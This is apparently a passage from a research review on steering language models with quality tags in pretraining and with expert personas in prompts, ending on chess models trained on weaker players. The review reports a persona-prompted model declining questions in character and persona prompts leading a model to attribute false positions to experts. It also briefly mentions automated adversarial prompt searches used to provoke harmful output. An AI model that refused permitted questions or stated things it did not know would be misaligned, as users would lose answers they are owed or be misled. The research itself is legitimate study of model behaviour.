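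Their remedy is another form of conditioning. They group the demonstrations by style, label each group, and use different labels to make the robot try different approaches. After a real robot practised folding clothes for two rounds of 20 attempts, this method succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a similar practice loop without the style labels and 75% for the starting model. With 20 test attempts per method, the gap between 95% and 90% is a single success, so the test is stronger evidence for practice than for the style labels.

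## Language models trained with quality tags

RECAP writes its labels into the robot's text prompt, and the same method works for text. A developer can grade a language model's training documents, put each grade in front of its document as a tag, and later start a prompt with the best tag. Experiments since 2023 have consistently found that such tags reduce unwanted text. Results are mixed on whether tags make a model more capable, partly because the experiments measure two different effects. A model may learn faster from tagged text, even if later prompts contain no tag. It may also write better text when the prompt starts with the best tag, which is the effect that conditioning depends on.

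### How a tag gets into the model

The grade can come from a small classifier, from another language model, or from information that comes with a web page, such as its address. A program turns the grade into a tag, which is either a special token or a few ordinary words. The model then learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it, including the tag.

Developers have to decide whether the tag itself counts in the training loss. If it does, the loss for one document is

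−log p(tag) − log p(text | tag)

If they mask the tag, only the second term remains. That term teaches the model how text with one tag differs from text with another, so a user can request the good tag whether or not it was masked in training. The first term trains the model to predict the tag itself, which may be wasteful when the tag is a long web address. Gao and colleagues masked the addresses because counting them slightly lowered the model's scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained with each document's type, language, subject and source placed before its text. The developers counted these labels at first and masked them later, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use them.

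Some of the training text must also be untagged. When Gao and colleagues put an address before every document, the model performed badly on prompts without one. It answered 28.8% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for a model trained in the standard way. They therefore left the addresses out of the last tenth of training.

### Less toxic text on request

Most later work builds on an experiment by Korbak, Shi and colleagues in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained small language models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens each, and wanted to reduce abusive language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

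An automatic scorer graded each sentence or line of code. A program put a "good" token before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, and the training loss included both tokens. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents. When using the model, the researchers started each text with the good token.

A classifier scored abusive language by estimating the probability that each text was toxic. Over 4,096 samples, the score averaged 0.0141 for a standard model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, a nearly thirteenfold reduction. The tagged model was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, so producing cleaner text did not reduce its basic language skill.

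The classifier that scored the samples had also tagged the training data, so it would have missed the same kinds of abuse in both. The standard model's low average suggests that nearly all of its text was already clean, so the good tag called for the most common kind of writing in the data. The experiment shows that a tag can suppress a rare fault, which is much easier than getting a model to write exceptionally well.

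Adding the tags early helped. When Korbak and colleagues introduced them only for the second half of training, the score for leaking personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 when they used tags throughout.

The tagged models were also more robust over ten rounds in which another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. But their scores kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. The abusive sentences were still in the training data, so the models had learned to write them.

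Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, try to make the model follow the tag even when the surrounding text conflicts with it. They replace the two tokens with 844 semantic features, which enter the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model withstood attacks that defeated ordinary prompting on comparable open models. These tests measured how well the model's output can be controlled, not how capable the model is.

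### Tagging or filtering

Developers could also delete the bad text, which is the equivalent of top-percent cloning. Korbak and colleagues tried this by dropping documents with low average scores and repeating the others to keep the total amount of training the same. Tagging led to less abuse and fewer leaks of personal information than filtering, but filtering led to better code style.

Their evidence about programming ability is mixed. They measured how closely each model's output matched that of a much larger OpenAI model, and on code the filtered model did worst of all the methods. They also used HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, filtering was the only feedback method that matched standard training. HumanEval deserves more weight than similarity to the larger model because it checks whether programs work, and on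 this evidence filtering was at least as good as tagging for code.

Tagging did better for mathematics in a larger experiment. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on five levels. They then trained models on only the top level, the top two or the top three, always with the tags attached. Including the lower levels consistently gave better results. The model trained on only the top level eventually got worse with more training, probably because the same few documents were repeated so often.

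Top-percent cloning probably failed on Atari for a similar reason, though it performed nearly as well as conditioning on the robot datasets. Tagging may have a larger advantage over filtering in language, because even a badly written page can teach a model facts and vocabulary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) is consistent with this, although it does not involve tags. In its larger models, training on unfiltered web text eventually gave lower prediction loss than training on filtered text, and this happened earlier as models grew.

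### Web addresses as tags

Results on abuse and code style provide little evidence about whether tags can raise ability. Gao and colleagues tested this using web addresses as tags, which are free to collect. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses cut the data needed by a third.

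None of these prompts contained an address, so the result reflects faster learning. Scrambling the addresses into meaningless codes did not remove the benefit, so the addresses seem to help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together, rather than because a name such as an encyclopedia's suggests reliability.

As described earlier, adding the address of a trivia site to prompts without worked examples raised the same model's score on common-sense questions by about six points. In the main tests, which used five worked examples per prompt and no address, the model scored 63.8% on the same kind of question, about nine points more than with neither. The address therefore raised the score about two thirds as much as the examples did.

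Adding a suitable address for each test raised the ten-test average only from 56.7% to 57.2% when the prompts already contained five examples. Addresses and examples seem to help in much the same way, by showing the model what kind of text should come next. In this case, the addresses mostly brought out an ability that examples also brought out.

### Coarse and fine quality scores

A web address is at best an indirect sign of quality. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared addresses with explicit quality scores. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, each of which came with a score from 0 to 5 for educational value.

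The scores did not speed up learning. With no tag in the prompt, the model trained with scores averaged 46.6% on nine tests, against 46.7% for a standard model. Starting the prompt with "Quality Score: 5" raised the average to 47.0%, but the 0.3-point difference from the standard model is small enough to be chance.

Full web addresses did help in the same set-up. The model trained with them averaged 47.8% and matched the standard model's final result after only 60 billion tokens. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' recipe, which ends with an untagged phase, but it gave no improvement over standard training. They suggest that differences in the data, models or testing software could explain the discrepancy.

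In a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason the quality scores had failed. The collection already excluded pages that scored below 3, so the rounded scores had only three values left. They instead wrote the unrounded scores as two-digit numbers between 25 and 50. The new model averaged 47.3% and, like the model trained with addresses, matched the standard model after 60 billion tokens.

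It is unclear how much of this gain came from information about quality. In the same study, a model trained with five made-up tokens, identical on every document, averaged 47.1%, only 0.2 points less than the model trained with fine scores. The researchers also tested the fine-score model only with an empty tag, so their result is about faster learning and does not show what happens when a user asks for a score of 50.

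Amplifying the request did not clearly make the coarse scores work either. In their first study, Fan and colleagues applied a guidance weight to the model's next-word predictions, much as Frans and colleagues did with robot actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated short continuations of 50 prompts on each of two subjects from 1 to 10. With a weight of 1.5, asking for a score of 5 raised the rating on history prompts from 5.36 to 6.45.

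The same amplified phrase raised a standard model, which had never trained with such tags, from 5.52 to 7.04. On health prompts, the tagged model improved and the standard one got slightly worse. Training with the tags therefore gave no consistent advantage.

Amplifying topic tags had a clearer effect, but guidance strengthens whatever is associated with a tag, whether or not it is true. With a fashion-blog tag and a guidance weight of 4, a model generated the explanation that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery.

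### How tags can slow learning

Tags can also make a model worse when they are missing from the prompt. Castillo and colleagues use a simple formula that helps to explain why. If f stands for the kind of source a text comes from, an untagged prediction is a weighted average over the possible sources:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, f) × p(f | text)

A language model's predictions depend on knowing how each kind of source writes and on recognising the source from the text so far. Because a tag identifies the source, training on tagged text teaches the model how each kind of source writes but gives it little practice at recognising the source without a tag.

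*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) measured the drawback with artificial text. Each sequence followed one of 32 grammars, determined by five two-way choices. In training, half of the sequences carried labels that revealed one, three or all five of the choices, and a comparison model was trained without labels. The researchers then gave each model the unlabelled beginning of a sequence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

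| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Three choices labelled | All five choices labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Given five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels could not identify which grammar they were continuing. Given 25, they did as well as the comparison model or slightly better. The labelled models predicted the text much more accurately when the prompt included the labels.

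This matches one of Fan and colleagues' results. Their model trained with web addresses was barely ahead of the standard one when prompts contained no examples (46.9% against 46.7%), but clearly ahead with five. Gao and colleagues also measured their data savings with five examples in each prompt. Fan and colleagues failed to reproduce those savings even with five examples, so prompt length does not explain the failure. The artificial grammars were all equally good, so the experiment that used them concerns recognising a source rather than asking for a better one.

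### Large gains in mathematics and code

The strongest evidence that a tag can raise ability on request comes from Cui and colleagues, who work mostly at NVIDIA. They continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 106 billion tokens. About a fifth of this text came from a collection of mathematics and code, and they tagged only those documents. A grading model assessed the documents for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision.

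The table compares average test scores across the studies. The tests differ, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Study and tag | Standard training | Tagged training, no tag in prompt | Tagged training, good tag in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, web address | 55.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Fan and colleagues, full web address | 46.7 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Fan and colleagues, coarse score | 46.7 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
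| Fan and colleagues (follow-up), fine score | 46.7 | 47.3 | not tested |
| Cui and colleagues, five levels | 46.8 | 46.8 | 53.1 |

Web addresses mostly helped the models learn faster. By contrast, Cui and colleagues' tags made no difference to the average score unless the prompt included one, which raised the score by more than six points.

Most of that gain came from the four tests of mathematics and code, where the average rose from 39.5 to 50.8. On the other four, multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, it rose only from 54.1 to 55.2. Fan and colleagues used mostly tests like these last four, so their results conflict less with these than the overall averages suggest. A tag probably has more influence when the model has to write a whole solution than when it only chooses between given answers.

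The results for each tag also show that asking for the highest quality was not always best:

| Tag in the prompt | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) | Code (MBPP) | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
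| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

The headline figure of 53.1 comes from the medium-high tag, which scored highest on these same tests. Asking for the top grade instead gives 51.7, still well above standard training.

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, even the low tag raised the score by more than nine points. Only documents from the mathematics and code collection carried tags, so any tag probably suggested that such a document was coming. Part of the benefit therefore came from indicating the source. On the other three tests in the table, all four higher tags beat having no tag, while the low tag gained about one point at most and lost almost ten in school maths, so on those tests the model was responding to the grade.

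The high tag did especially badly when Cui and colleagues continued the training on code alone. With that tag, the model scored 36.0 on HumanEval, slightly less than with no tag, while with the medium-low tag it scored 44.8. One reason is that only about 3.5% of the code had the top grade. The grades were also a poor measure of whether code works. On MBPP, programs written under the high tag were longer than those written under the medium-low tag, and more of them failed because they tried to import software that was not available in the test.

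In one version of MBPP, asking for high quality cut the score from 49.6 to 21.8. The model had given its functions more descriptive names than the automatic tests used, so correct programs failed. The figures in the table come from a corrected version that supplies the names. The model produced more of what the grader rated highly, which included a professional style as well as correct answers.

Tags still helped models that had seen far more text. Cui and colleagues continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already processed 12 trillion tokens. It scored 65.8 on HumanEval with tags and 55.2 without them. After 18 trillion tokens, tags raised the school maths score from 78.3 to 87.5 but lowered the MBPP score from 60.0 to 55.3.

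They also replaced the five grades with short written critiques and started prompts with praise such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise." This raised the eight-test average to 55.7. However, they chose the wording by trying 50 candidates on the tests themselves. A standard model given the same choice of critiques rose from 46.8 to 49.6, so some of the improvement did not depend on training with tags.

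### Tags added after pretraining

Developers can also add tags when they fine-tune a finished model. Quark, a 2022 method, sorts a model's outputs into groups by reward and gives each group its own token. SteerLM, from 2023, lets users set values for several attributes of a reply, such as helpfulness.

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared reward tags with the simpler method of fine-tuning on only the best replies. The models suggested replies for customer-service agents, and a reply counted as good if its meaning was close enough to what the human agent had said. Offline methods like these raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5%, depending on the dataset.

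They expected tags to beat fine-tuning on the best replies only if the discarded replies contained something the model did not already know. A finished language model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so it may have little left to learn from the bad replies. Stitching also offers little extra help. It requires a point where two conversations share the same text, so that the model can switch from one to the other, and conversations that begin differently never arrive at exactly the same text.

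Cui and colleagues also found smaller gains at this stage, where tags raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three fine-tuning datasets. They suggest the gains were smaller because developers had already selected this data so carefully that the good and bad examples differed too little.

### Asking for more than the top tag

No one in these experiments requested a grade above the highest one in the training data. Korbak and colleagues' two tokens don't allow such a request. Cui and colleagues used ordinary words as grades, so a user could type "very high", but they tested only the five grades from training. The two-digit scores in Fan and colleagues' follow-up would suit the purpose best, because a user could ask for 60 from a model that has learned what separates 30 from 40.

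The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who put web addresses in their prompts, including some invented ones, such as the address of a made-up quiz site. A set that included invented addresses still raised average performance slightly, so a model can respond sensibly to an unfamiliar tag. But a quiz site is a familiar kind of page, even under a new name, whereas a request for better work than any in the training data would require the model to extrapolate beyond the quality it has seen.

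The trends Cui and colleagues measured are mixed evidence that this would work. Scores were still rising at the top grade in school maths, but had already begun to fall in competition maths and on HumanEval.

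## Expert personas in prompts

A quality tag works because a developer put it in the training data, whereas "you are an expert" relies on associations the model learned from ordinary text. Such associations probably exist, since a text predictor infers from context what kind of author it is continuing, including how competent that author is. But most people type the phrase to a chatbot that already acts as a capable assistant. In controlled tests on such models, expert personas have changed the style of answers much more than their accuracy.

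### Bugs in the prompt

Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code but did not train as an assistant, tended to match the quality of the code in its prompt. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, for example with an off-by-one error. They then gave Codex a new problem, preceded by three solved ones whose solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong.

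Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after clean ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that larger models still wrote more correct code overall than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. In the training data, buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, and a larger model is presumably better at picking up this pattern.

Instructing Codex to write correct code helped only a little. With no examples, it did significantly worse than it was capable of, although good examples may have helped partly by showing what kind of answer the task required. The researchers thought it unlikely that the bugs had simply confused the model, because its training data contained plenty of poor code.

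### Early reports of gains

The first tests of personas on chatbots were encouraging. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were a particular kind of person. The model did best as an expert in the exact subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated field.

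However, the main comparison did not include a prompt with no persona. Its neutral roles were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", and a model playing an average student would not be expected to give its best answer. The experiment shows that the model could play characters with more or less knowledge, but not whether the expert persona did better than the model with no persona.

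*ExpertPrompting* (2023) automated the idea by having a language model describe a distinguished expert suited to each instruction, then answer as that expert. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported that a two-stage role prompt beat a plain question on most of twelve benchmarks. The role prompt also mostly beat "Let's think step by step", a phrase that gets a model to write out its reasoning. The paper suggested that this was because the role also triggers step-by-step reasoning. If so, the benefit came from the extra reasoning and should disappear in models that write out their reasoning anyway.

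Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to reproduce several such results with 750 hand-checked reasoning questions. Across six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, expert prompts raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which could easily be chance. The original claim for ExpertPrompting rested mainly on ratings of answer quality, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues counted correct answers.

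Scores were also about 1% higher with emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career", a difference within the range of chance. "Let's think step by step" made no difference on average, despite large gains in the original study. The newest of the models seemed to reason step by step without the phrase, but that can't fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 often didn't and the phrase didn't help it either.

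### Tests with an answer key

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, made the missing comparison between prompts with a persona and prompts without one. They tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions, using models from four open families. No role did significantly better than the prompt without a role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than other roles.

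Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role separately for each question would greatly raise accuracy. This gain is mostly what luck would produce, rather than hidden ability brought out by the right prompt. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the correct one 94% of the time, and here there were 162 roles to choose from. Choosing roles this way also requires already knowing the answers. When they trained classifiers to predict the best role instead, the predictions were often no better than picking one at random.

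In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested personas on harder questions, which leave more room for improvement. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with a relevant PhD score about 65%, and 300 from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. They asked six models each question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts described a "world-class expert" in a named field, and others described a layperson, a young child or a toddler.

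On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with five expert personas, including a gain of 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model from the same family, showed no such gain.

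Low-knowledge personas often hurt performance. All three lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA Diamond. Oddly, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". With so many combinations of model and persona, a few large differences will appear by chance, which is a reason not to take the engineering expert's 8.9 points too seriously.

The baseline prompt in these tests already told the model, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The experiment therefore measured what a specific expert persona adds to a general claim of intelligence. This is close to how people use a commercial chatbot, but it might hide a benefit that both prompts share. Zheng and colleagues' control prompt contained only the question, which makes a large hidden benefit less likely.

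Forecasting questions test a model on outcomes that did not yet exist when it was trained. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions about events in late 2024. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so they had plenty of room to improve.

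Telling a model that it was a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, improved the score by only 0.001. In a second study that added two reasoning models, a longer version of the persona improved it by 0.002. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. The short persona did make the forecasts bolder, increasing their average distance from 50% from 13.4 points to 17.1.

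Other phrases meant to encourage good work did not help either. Promising a tip, raising the personal stakes and appealing to emotion each worsened the score by 0.004 to 0.006, again within the range of chance. In the main analysis of the first study, only two prompts had clear effects. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, and asking the model to propose, evaluate and select among forecasts worsened it by 0.033. In the second study, a procedure written by real superforecasters worsened the score by 0.023.

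The most promising prompts included a question about how often similar events had happened. They improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014, but the gain was statistically significant only in a simpler secondary analysis. These prompts specified a useful step, whereas the superforecaster persona required the model to infer what a superforecaster would do.

### When the format of an answer changes

An answer key measures accuracy only if the scoring program can tell which answer the model chose. Personas can make the chosen answer harder to identify, and the resulting errors can make the measured accuracy too high or too low.

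Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. Their suggested explanation is that a persona pushes the model into following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They also compared five small models, and had another language model rate answers to open questions on a scale from 1 to 10:

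| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert persona | Rated answers, no persona | Rated answers, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 6.78 | 6.73 |

Llama's 22-point drop is hard to explain as a failure of memory, because its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% or so that random guessing among four options would get. The persona probably disrupted how the model gave its answers, for instance by making it favour one letter or reply in a form that the scoring missed. The smaller losses on Qwen and Mistral, of one to three points, are better evidence of the persona's effect on accuracy.

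The opposite error may explain much of the strongest recent evidence for personas. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested expert roles on 20 models and seven benchmarks, and report that roles frequently beat ordinary prompts, by as much as 44 points. The biggest gain came from Gemma 3 12B on five-option algebra problems. It scored 20.9% with a plain prompt, 23.2% when told to think step by step and 67.3% with an expert role.

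A score of 20.9% is about what guessing would produce, yet the same model solved 86.2% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with a plain prompt, so it very probably had some idea how to solve these problems too. The scoring program took the first text in a reply that matched the expected answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E. If a reply opened with working, the program could therefore score a letter that wasn't the model's answer. A role prompt that led the model to state its choice sooner could raise its score even if its algebra didn't improve.

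On GSM8K, where a plain prompt already scored well, the effects were much smaller. For nine of the larger models, the expert role changed the score by −1.4 to +3.6 points. Khan and colleagues chose the role for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by trying all eight on a smaller model and keeping the best for each benchmark, which favours the role prompts. When GPT-4.1 chose its own role for the algebra problems, it scored 68.5%, against 80.3% with no role. These results do not rule out real gains for some models, but they give little reason to expect a gain from any particular prompt.

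Refusals can also lower a score without any loss of knowledge. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, it stayed in character and declined to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, usually because the persona lacked the relevant expertise.

### What judges reward

Personas look much better when a person or another model rates the answers. Hu and colleagues found that expert personas raised ratings in five of eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information from text. Ratings fell for mathematics, coding and the humanities. Several of these figures match the results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average over all eight categories barely changed. Its gain of 0.40 in reasoning was smaller than the margin of error on either score.

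Some of the gains clearly came from presentation. The model without a persona wrote two plain sentences when asked to draft an email requesting feedback on a report, and scored 7 out of 10. With a writing persona, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of questions, and scored 9. But a maths persona led Mistral to give a confused answer to a probability question about two dice, which it had answered correctly without the persona.

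In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured separately the qualities that an overall rating combines. They wrote 1,140 open questions and 38 expert descriptions. A search program shortlisted suitable experts for each question, a language model picked one, and GPT-4o mini answered in that role. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

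The chosen expert persona raised the average rating for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01, and the average of all six ratings barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. The simple prompt "You are an expert economist" had a smaller effect on depth and clarity and none on accuracy.

Whether the trade was worthwhile depended on the type of question. The chosen expert scored slightly higher than no persona on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests to explain a concept, such as how interest rates affect inflation (4.32 against 4.44). Someone with chest pain may well want a cautious, specialised answer, but clarity is usually what a person learning economics wants.

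Real requests show a larger trade-off. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected conversations in which users had assigned a chatbot a role, then made a second version of each request with the role removed. To both versions they added the same explicit rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, which a program could check. A language model judged the other qualities with a checklist. The table gives the change that the persona produced, as a percentage of each scale:

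| Model | Expert depth | Completeness of the work | Obeying explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

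The gains in depth can be more than a change of tone. One user asked for Python code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model outlined a generic prediction program. With "as a data scientist" added, it dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. The rating for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The model could evidently already produce this information, but the prompt without a role did not elicit it.

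Ji and colleagues found that the gains in depth and completeness remained when they controlled for answer length, and when judges from three other model families scored a sample of 200 pairs. Ratings of factual correctness rose with some judges and fell with others. The experiment therefore shows that personas produce more expert-looking and more complete work, but not that the work is more often right.

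Instruction-following declined in every case, and length did not explain it. The decline was largest for rules about the answer's wording and smaller for rules about its outer structure. A likely reason is that an expert persona pulls the model towards the way experts normally write. For example, a cardiologist's guideline normally contains commas, so the model may use them even when told not to. Cui and colleagues saw something similar with quality tags, where the top tag led to more descriptive function names that broke the automatic tests.

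Judges can disagree about whether an expert persona improves a model's advice. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 detailed files about well-known experts and asked four judge models to compare its advice with and without a file. One judge preferred the advice given with a file 61% of the time, and another only 17%. The judges were much more consistent when Kassis gave them an answer key.

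### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Some gains from personas may come from having more text in the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested two small models trained on the reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. On open questions about reasoning, coding and science, nearly any persona raised their ratings. In reasoning, R1-Llama-8B's average rating was 5.35 without a persona, 6.35 with the matching expert and 6.24 across all twelve personas, which included a critic and a safety monitor.

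If a critic persona helps with science questions about as much as a scientist persona does, the claim of expertise adds little. Hu and colleagues think a long, structured prompt activates habits of reasoning that these models learned in training. However, the comparison was between personas, so it does not separate the effect of a long prompt from the effect of having any role at all. Irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful control.

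The benefit also depended on the test. On MMLU, personas lowered R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 52.6% to an average of 35.1%. Length cannot explain all of the benefit in ordinary assistants, since the gains in depth that Ji and colleagues found remained after a correction for length.

### More to lose than to gain

An expert persona may add so little accuracy because post-training already makes a competent author the default. We can see how this changes what a prompt can do in the earlier example, where a tenth of authors are experts who are right 90% of the time and the rest are right 60% of the time.

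If a model simply imitates those authors, a prompt that perfectly selects the experts raises its accuracy by 27 points, and one that selects the non-experts lowers it by only 3. If post-training has made the model behave like an expert 95% of the time, it is already right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 88.5% of the time. The expert prompt then raises accuracy by 1.5 points, while the non-expert prompt lowers it by 28.5.

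Most of the evidence suggests that personas lower a model's accuracy more easily than they raise it. In Basil and colleagues' tests, low-knowledge personas often reduced accuracy, while expert ones rarely increased it. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe car models, then used the descriptions to identify photographs with an image classifier. The classifier was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a twenty-year-old. A persona can easily make a model omit or misstate information the model has, but it can't supply information the model lacks.

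A gain of 1.5 points would also be hard to detect, because the differences Basil and colleagues report have margins of error of around six points either way. Their results rule out a large, general benefit from expert personas but not a very small one.

Lennart Meincke, one of Basil's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that personas matter "less today" than people assumed when language models first appeared. Improved post-training could explain this, but the early gains were uncertain. Vaugrante and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and other older models in 2024 and found little benefit.

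The explanation also has to account for questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Meincke says that a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may be right in only a few attempts. The model can therefore produce the correct answer, and a signal that correlated with correctness could make it do so more often. "Expert" does not seem to be such a signal, since the right and wrong answers that a trained assistant might give to a physics question probably sound about equally expert.

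An expert persona does add depth, because the default assistant writes for a general reader and leaves out specialised material. The persona changes whom the model writes for and how much it includes. This would explain why larger, more capable Qwen models gained about as much as smaller ones, with the gain in depth staying near 19 points from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters.

A model without post-training should have more to gain from an expert prompt. Codex is consistent with this, since its default code was clearly worse than its best, but the improvement came from three correct examples, and a direct request did little. The web addresses that helped Gao and colleagues' model were cues from its training data. The most direct test would be to give the same expert persona to one model before and after post-training, which none of these experiments did. None of the prompts specified an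 author better than any human, either.

### Knowledge that a persona does not supply

Newer models are starting to score too close to the maximum for tests to show differences between prompts. Kassis gave Claude Sonnet 5 engineering tasks with planted problems and compared four conditions: no persona, a one-line persona, a profile that a model had written from memory, and a longer file compiled from the expert's published work. The model found 94–97% of the problems in every condition. On 16 further scenarios that called for applying the expert's principles, every condition scored at least 94%. Only much harder tasks could show whether the model had picked up the expert's judgement.

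The conditions did differ on 20 obscure questions about what the experts had said. The model answered all 20 with the compiled file, but never more than 10 without source material, whether or not it had a persona. A plain keyword search of the same sources got 15 to 17, so most of the improvement came from access to the information.

Personas without sources also introduced errors, because they made the model more willing to answer without giving it more knowledge. With no persona, the model never attributed a wrong position to an expert on these questions, because it declined when it did not know. With the one-line persona, it attributed wrong positions on one to three questions, depending on the grader, and with the profile written from memory, on three or four. These numbers are small, but all four graders saw the same pattern.

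## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Written work rarely comes with an agreed measure of its author's ability, but every regular chess player has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Researchers can therefore train a model only on games by players below a certain rating and check whether it plays above that level. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them, and a player rated 500 points above can expect about 95%.

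### Learning from weaker players

*Transcendence* describes an experiment in which researchers trained three transformers, with 50 million parameters each, on human chess games. The games came from about a billion played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. One model learned only from players rated 1000 or lower, another from players rated up to 1300, and the third from players rated up to 1500.

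The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. The text listed the moves and then the result, but no ratings, so users had no quality signal to request. The models had to work out the rules from this text, without seeing a board. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

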